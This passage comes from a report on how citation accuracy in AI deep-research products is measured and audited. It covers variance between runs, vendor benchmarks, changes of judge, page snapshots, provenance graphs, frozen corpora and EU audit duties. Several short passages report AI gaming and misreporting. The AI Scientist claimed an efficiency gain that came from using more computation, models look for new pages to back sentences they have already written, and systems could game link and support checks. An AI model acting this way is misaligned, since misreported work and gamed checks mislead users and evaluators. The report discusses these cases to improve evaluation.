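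It is tempting to conclude that two-thirds of the sources changed overnight. But Tannenbaum had one set of answers per day, and a second request on the same day might have produced just as much turnover. Mehri and colleagues prove that a study with one request per occasion can't separate random variation from real change. A simplified version of their argument uses two systems:

- **System A** has a fixed pool of suitable sources and shows each one in 60 percent of its answers.
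- **System B** shows each source in its pool in 75 percent of its answers, but a source has only an 80 percent chance of being in the pool on any given day.

If both systems cite a particular page today, each has a 60 percent chance of citing it tomorrow (for system B, 0.80 × 0.75). A researcher who sends one request a day therefore cannot distinguish the systems, however many days the test runs. The difference appears when the researcher sends two requests on the same day, because the second answer repeats the source 60 percent of the time for system A and 75 percent for system B.

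In July 2026, the team sent ChatGPT 100 queries, three times each on 12 occasions over six days, and measured the overlap between the sets of websites it cited. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.304 between requests on the same occasion and 0.279 between requests on different days. Most of the variation therefore appeared immediately, before the web or the product had time to change. In Google's AI Overviews, two identical requests on the same day shared about two-thirds of their cited addresses.

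Repeated answers show whether a product is stable only if each was generated separately. Tannenbaum's data for 4 and 5 June were exact duplicates, which could mean that the products gave identical answers, that a cache returned stored ones, or that the collection system reused old results. Tannenbaum therefore left out the comparison between those days. Treating the duplicates as new answers would have made the products look perfectly stable.

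These studies measured which sources appear, not whether the sources support the claims. A product could cite different pages every time, and those pages could still support 80 percent of its claims. Seo and colleagues found that failure rates in CiteTrace differed by no more than five percentage points between the two halves of their 15-day window. Averages over thousands of questions can evidently be steadier than the citations in a single answer. A test that runs 100 tasks once each averages out much less of the variation between runs.

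Asking more queries on one day doesn't correct for something that affects all the answers that day, such as a software update or a fault in the search service. Mehri and colleagues simulated this for the persistence of cited sources. They used a common method for calculating 95 percent confidence intervals, which allows for variation between queries but not between days. The intervals contained the true value 76 percent of the time with 25 queries but only 16 percent with 1,600, because the extra queries made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true value.

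The same reasoning applies to reference accuracy. For a fixed set of *n* tasks, with *k* runs of each on *d* separate days, the variance of the average score is roughly:

Variance = (variance between days) / *d* + (variance between runs) / (*n* × *d* × *k*)

Adding tasks reduces the error from task sampling but not the error from daily shifts in a product's accuracy. Suppose accuracy shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 points. A one-day test then has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even with thousands of tasks. Testing on four separate days would halve that margin. An evaluator who tests on only one day also cannot estimate how large the daily shifts are.

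### What a published score should include

Mehri and colleagues end their paper with an 11-item checklist for reporting how often AI systems cite particular sources. They disclose that their company sells such measurements, and one of the failed studies they describe is their own. The checklist needs only small changes to work for reference accuracy.

| Checklist item | What it would mean for a reference accuracy score |
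|---|---|
| Level of detail | Whether different addresses for the same page count as one source |
| Metric | The formula, including whether it averages by task or by citation |
| Requests per occasion | How many times each task ran, and whether the score combines the runs |
| Dates | The first and last day of testing, and how many separate days it covered |
| Rule for combining occasions | Whether a claim passes if it has support in any run, most runs or all of them |
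| Uncertainty | Whether the margin of error allows for differences between days |
| Missing results | How the evaluator treated failed runs, reports without citations and unread pages |
| Choice of questions | Where the tasks came from and how much weight each one has |
| Access route | App or API, model name, location, device and any outside data provider |
| Conditions | Whether the score covers all factual claims or only those with a link |
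| Extrapolation | Whether the conclusions go beyond the period of the test |

Tannenbaum also asks evaluators to report the product mode, whether search was on, and what they did to avoid stored answers. Product mode matters especially for deep research, because OpenAI has kept that name through several changes of version and model. The model name matters too. In the score tables for the two FACT tests, the OpenAI entry is "OpenAI Deep Research" in DeepResearch Bench and "O3 Deep Research" in FINDER, and a reader can't tell from the names whether these were the same system.

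### Tests by vendors and changes of judge

Vendors also publish their own rankings. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, contains 100 tasks adapted from requests by the company's users. Perplexity's deep research product came first, scoring 70.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 67.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. Google's agent scored 59.0 percent, and OpenAI's agent scored 52.1 percent with o3 and 41.9 percent with o4-mini.

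Perplexity's control of the test doesn't prove that the result is biased, and parts of the design worked against its own product. The researchers sampled requests where users had been unhappy with Perplexity's previous response. They also sent tasks back for revision if Perplexity scored above 90 percent on them, as it did on about 45 percent of the tasks. This removed many tasks that were easy for Perplexity, but there was no equivalent check for tasks that were poorly suited to its competitors. The tasks still reflect what Perplexity's users ask for, and the company may have improved its product in response to the same complaints.

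The versions differed in age. The OpenAI models date from June 2025 and Google's from December 2025, while Perplexity's best result used Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. The ranking may accurately describe what each vendor offered through the routes the researchers used, but it can't show which company designs better research agents.

The most informative comparison in *DRACO* tests the same models in two set-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.7 percent with Anthropic's search and code tools and 67.2 percent inside Perplexity's product. Opus 4.6 scored 59.8 and 70.5 percent. Each pair of scores has the same model name, so something else in the set-up must explain most of the gap. Perplexity's researchers credit how their system organises the work. But its search index and instructions also differ, and the researchers wrote the prompts for the versions that used Anthropic's tools, so the cause remains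 unclear.

*DRACO* grades each report against an average of 39 criteria. About five concern citations, mainly whether the report correctly cites primary sources, so none of these percentages is a reference accuracy score. The margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points beside the scores show how much the grades varied when the judge graded the same reports again, not how much the scores would vary if the products wrote new reports.

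*DRACO* used Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge, then repeated the grading with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order of the systems stayed the same, but their scores rose or fell. When a public leaderboard replaces its judge, scores can therefore change suddenly even if the products haven't.

A change of judge can shift products' scores by different amounts. At the FACT judge's measured error rates, products with true accuracies of 90 and 50 percent would score 87 and 52. If a new judge wrongly accepted 20 percent of unsupported citations instead of 8, the scores would be 88 and 58. The weaker product would appear to have gained six points and the stronger product one point.

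A leaderboard can avoid this by grading the old reports again with the new judge before adding new products. Du and colleagues have made regrading easier for DeepResearch Bench by publishing the reports alongside the scores. For citation accuracy, the new judge also needs the same page text that the old one used. If it downloads the pages again, a change in the score could come from the new judge or from changes to the pages.

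## What would make citations auditable?

Evaluators can keep some of the missing records themselves, but they need the vendor's help with others. The proposals below are ordered by how much they require of vendors, starting with what outsiders can do alone.

### Saving the cited pages

When a report arrives, the evaluator's fetcher can open every cited page and save a copy. A useful copy includes the address in the report, the address it led to, the time, the status code and the text. A new judge can then work from the same text as the old one, and other researchers can check individual verdicts. If the evaluator waits, pages may disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have done so.

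Rerunning a test is a poor substitute for saving traces of the original run. A single run of *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual test of web-browsing agents, can take days and use hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Search rankings, page contents and availability by country may also change between runs, so the researchers kept every trace.

A snapshot requires nothing from the vendor, but it records what the evaluator's fetcher received, which may differ from what the agent read. If the agent used an older stored copy, an accurate citation may still fail. If a site blocks the fetcher, the snapshot contains only the blocking page.

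### Returning the passage

Vendors could return the passage that supports each claim. Eight research agents already do this in ScholarQA-CS2, the computer science test that Hwang and colleagues examined. The judge compares each claim with the excerpts, so it doesn't have to download the source. The test also covers two general language models, which often return only titles. A citation with only a title can earn at most half credit, so a system that never supplied excerpts couldn't score above 50 percent on citations, however good its sources. This limit rewards disclosure but penalises an agent that can't get the source's text for copyright reasons.

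Excerpts help readers find one sentence in a long document, and they let evaluators judge pages that their fetchers can't open. But the evaluator then depends on the vendor for the evidence. Rao and colleagues list as a separate problem to study quoted text that doesn't appear on the cited page. If there is a snapshot of the page, a program can search it for the excerpt. Even a genuine excerpt can mislead if the next sentence on the page says that the survey covered only language-school students.

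An excerpt doesn't prove that the model used the source, because it can be a post-rationalization like any other citation. The vendor's software could provide better evidence by logging each passage it gives the model before the model writes a claim. The log would show whether the cited passage was found only afterwards. The model might still have written the claim without using the passage, as some models did in the experiments with altered facts.

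### Checking links before the report goes out

A vendor can prevent invented links by not letting the model write addresses. Tay's *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* describes one way to do this. A database gives each piece of text an identifier, the model writes only the identifier beside its claim, and ordinary software replaces it with the full reference. If the model makes up an identifier, the software finds no match and flags it.

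Tay suspects that many of the best academic tools run checks of this kind. The checks are easier for these tools because they search their own databases, but an agent on the open web could number the pages it opens in the same way. The model could still attach a valid identifier to the wrong claim.

Rao and colleagues tested their link-checking tool, urlhealth, on three models with web search, using 435 questions written by experts. After choosing their links, the models could check them and replace bad ones over several rounds.

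| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken links without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Broken links in final answers with the tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Links the tool couldn't classify | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Average rounds of correction | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The final rates probably look better than they should because they leave out the unclassified links. When the researchers opened a sample of such links from their main dataset in a browser, 8.5 to 13.5 percent were dead, depending on the model. If the same shares apply here, 1.5 to 3 percent of the final links were broken.

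The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the links in the first row may not all have been citations. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers took OpenAI's links in the main dataset from the API field that lists the sources of each search, and Anthropic's from the search results. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question in that dataset and 11 with the tool. Part of the drop in broken links may therefore come from comparing all the links a search returned with only the links a model cited.

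The tool is only 83 lines of code, but the model has to act on its results. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still not live. The study didn't test research agents, which may have a hundred links to check in one report.

It also didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims. After a check shows that a link is dead, the model may search for another page that agrees with the sentence it has already written. The reader gets a working link, but the new page can't be the source of the claim. If the Internet Archive has a copy of the original page, linking to that copy would preserve the connection between the claim and the originally cited page.

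### Traces and provenance graphs

A vendor would have to release the trace to show how an agent got from its searches to its sentences. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system for scientists that opens its trace to audit agents, AI systems that check the saved files for problems. In one configuration, an audit agent can read and search the files but can't edit them, fetch web pages or rerun the research. Any new analysis goes into a separate folder.

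A long trace can still take hours to check. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe, for example, The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. It reported that its method made training more efficient, but the method had used more computation. The logs recorded what had run but not why the system had reported an improvement, and evaluators spent hours working through the code and logs.

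Rasheed and colleagues therefore define auditability by the effort that checking takes. A research agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them:

*E*(verify) ≪ *E*(generate)

The reviewers may use only the report, its cited sources and a provenance graph, which is a structured record of how each claim depends on its sources. A system fails if reviewers have to repeat its experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

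The graph has three kinds of node. A source node holds an address, an excerpt and a time. A reasoning node holds an inference and the name of the model that made it. A claim node holds a statement and its position in the report. Each connection has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a "supports" connection also has a strength between 0 and 1.

Suppose the translation-app agent found that the survey put the share of Brazilian adults learning a second language at 41 percent, but a newspaper article put it at 35 percent. An ordinary report might mention only the survey. The graph would show both sources, the conflict between them and the agent's stated reason for choosing 41 percent.

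The proposal includes four measures. The last two columns apply them to an invented report:

| Measure | Definition | Invented report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources | 8 of 10 claims | 80% |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim-source pairs in which the source supports the claim strongly enough | 9 of 12 pairs | 75% |
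| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the system reports | 1 of 4 conflicts | 25% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 20 minutes for 5 claims | 4 minutes |

Provenance soundness is much the same as reference accuracy. Contradiction transparency covers the conflicting evidence that support scores miss. But it counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that searched for only one side of a dispute would have little to report.

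The definition of auditability is also hard to apply because it doesn't specify what checking time should be compared with, or set a ratio. OpenAI's agent took 5 to 30 minutes per report at launch. At four minutes per claim, a person would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to check a report with 40 claims. The agent fails if this is compared with its own running time, but may pass if it is compared with the time a person would need to do the research. The paper's discussion of The AI Scientist suggests the second reading.

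A graph is also only as reliable as the way the system builds it. Software can record which text the model received and when, but the model writes the reasoning nodes and could invent a chain of inferences for a figure it recalled from training. Rasheed and colleagues want the system to record and check its reasoning while it writes, which would make such inventions harder but not impossible.

They illustrate the measures with a constructed example, not a test of a working product. They argue that graphs are practical because automated checks take milliseconds per claim and catch errors before they spread. But some of the studies they cite for this are about using graphs to improve an agent's memory and performance, so we still don't know what resources auditing citations this way would require.

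### Controlling what the agent can read

A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of documents that the evaluator supplies in place of the live web, so the evaluator knows what the agent could have read.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) built a corpus from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions with short answers. OpenAI's o3 searched for pages that supported each known answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the relevant passages and looking for missing evidence. The researchers added misleading pages on similar subjects, bringing the total to 100,195 documents for 830 questions. They dropped 137 questions for which they couldn't download every necessary page, so the corpus leaves out some of the sources that cause trouble in live tests.

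The main advantage is that researchers can change the search tool while keeping everything else the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches meaning. Citation precision here is the share of cited documents that students had marked as evidence for the question.

| Model | Citation precision with BM25 | Citation precision with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
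|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.0% | 58.5% |

Better search raised precision by 5 to 24 points. With the same search tool, o3 was still 33 points ahead of Claude Opus 4, so both the search tool and the model matter. CiteTrace, which compared commercial products, couldn't separate their effects. Newer models may differ less. The measure also doesn't test whether a document supports a particular sentence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses the same corpus to compare how agents behave with identical documents and search tools.

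*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a much larger collection, with either about 87 million English web pages from 2022 or more than 180 million documents from a late-2024 crawl. One service searches the collection, and another returns the stored text of any page in it. The judge can therefore read the same version of a page that the agent's search tool held, which an ordinary snapshot can't guarantee.

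Two open research agents that cite their sources scored slightly lower on a frozen corpus of 2022 pages than with commercial search. Citation precision fell from 89 to 85 percent for GPT-Researcher and from 86 to 81 percent for OpenDeepSearch. The averages were close, but scores for individual questions matched poorly between the two setups, and citation scores matched worst of all the measures. Different search results lead an agent to make different claims and cite different pages. An average from a frozen corpus may therefore be a fair guide to an agent's general performance, but it can't predict how accurate the citations in a particular live report will be.

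### Why closed products don't fit

Ning and colleagues also tested Perplexity's Sonar deep research model and an OpenAI search model, but only with the vendors' own search. The two models had citation precision of 56 and 58 percent. On inspection, they often cited a source for a whole section instead of a specific claim, and sometimes linked to pages that a crawler couldn't fully read. Part of their gap with GPT-Researcher may come from these citation habits and unreadable pages.

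The paper's results table has no frozen-corpus scores for either system. A closed product sends its queries to the vendor's own index, and an evaluator can't redirect them to another collection. An evaluator could put a frozen corpus on an outside search server for OpenAI's deep research models, but this would test the models rather than the product ChatGPT users have.

Even open systems may need changes. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong et al., 2026) found that existing open research agents typically couldn't work directly with its closed collections, so the researchers built their own agent. The test's 100 tasks are based on files that volunteers supplied, and each task has its own set of web pages. Some pages contain the necessary evidence, others are outdated, one-sided or wrong, and the rest are irrelevant. The researchers chose the evidence before writing a question that required it, so they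 know which sources a good report should cite.

This lets them measure the share of necessary sources that an agent cites, which they couldn't do by checking only the finished report. As the collections grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, that share fell from 65 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Its factual accuracy, which is the same measure as reference accuracy, fell only from 87 to 82 percent, so an agent can support most of its claims while missing half of the evidence it needed.

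### From a frozen corpus to the live web

Xie and colleagues repeated some of the English tasks with live search:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro, frozen | Gemini 2.5 Pro, live | Qwen3-235B, frozen | Qwen3-235B, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 76.3% | 75.9% | 59.0% | 60.3% |
| Necessary sources cited | 50.4% | 49.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |

Factual accuracy hardly changed, which is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two models. The share of necessary sources cited was consistent for Gemini but fell by 8 points for Qwen, the largest change Xie and colleagues report for either model, although they describe this measure as particularly consistent.

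The size of the collection also affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues expanded theirs to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the better search tool fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent, although that tool still beat BM25. *CORE* (2026) uses the same questions with 553 million documents from a collection that other researchers built. This is closer to real search because nobody chose the documents to suit the questions.

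A frozen corpus can't fully reproduce the paywalls, bot checks and changing pages of the live web. Its documents also go out of date, and models may have learned their contents in training, though an evaluator who controls the documents can alter them to test whether a model is answering from memory.

### Copyright, secrecy, privacy and gaming

Copyright limits what evaluators can share. Researchers must sign a research-only licence to use DeepResearchGym's 2022 pages, while the 2024 collection is available immediately. Evaluators could similarly restrict access to their snapshots and publish only short excerpts and a digital fingerprint of each page. Anyone with a copy of a page could then use the fingerprint to confirm that it matched the snapshot, but others would have to trust the evaluator or ask for access.

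Vendors also want to protect their search methods. Tay accepts this but thinks vendors should weigh it against researchers' wish for transparency. Consensus and SciSpace, two academic research tools, already show users some of the searches they ran and how many papers they found. Vendors can evidently disclose this much without publishing how they rank the results.

Privacy can conflict with auditing. DeepResearchGym doesn't record users' queries unless they agree, which protects their privacy but leaves no log for a later audit. Xie and colleagues used a program to remove personal details from the volunteers' files, then had people check the result. This is practical for 100 tasks but would be expensive for millions of users, so auditing only the evaluator's own questions is simpler.

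Gaming is harder to prevent. Once vendors know the measure, a system can pass link checks by citing home pages that always open and can pass support checks by copying sentences from its sources. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, but a system could lower that count by leaving steps out. Developers can also train on a public frozen corpus. Evaluators can reduce these problems by keeping some tasks secret and by pairing measures that are hard to game at the same time, such as support and the share of necessary sources cited.

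### Confidential access for an auditor

A vendor could also show the full records to an independent auditor, who would publish the findings but not the records. This would keep search methods, private data and copyrighted pages confidential, though the public would still have to trust the auditor. The auditor could send questions through ordinary accounts without warning, then ask for the logs of those runs, so that the vendor couldn't choose which ones to show. The auditor might report how often the agent had opened a cited page before writing the claim, and how often the text it received supported the claim.

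The closest real example comes from the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Its search function must now undergo independent audits, and OpenAI must assess risks and provide access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

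Stanciuc gives the end of November as the compliance deadline, while Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gives the end of December. The law allows four months after notification, which supports the later date. Either way, it is too early for audit results. None of these duties specifically covers citations, although an auditor could treat misleading citations as a risk of the search function. It is also unclear whether the designation covers deep research reports. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

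To find out whether the pages changed what the agent wrote, the auditor would need permission to rerun the agent on altered pages inside the vendor's own system, because logs alone would not show this.
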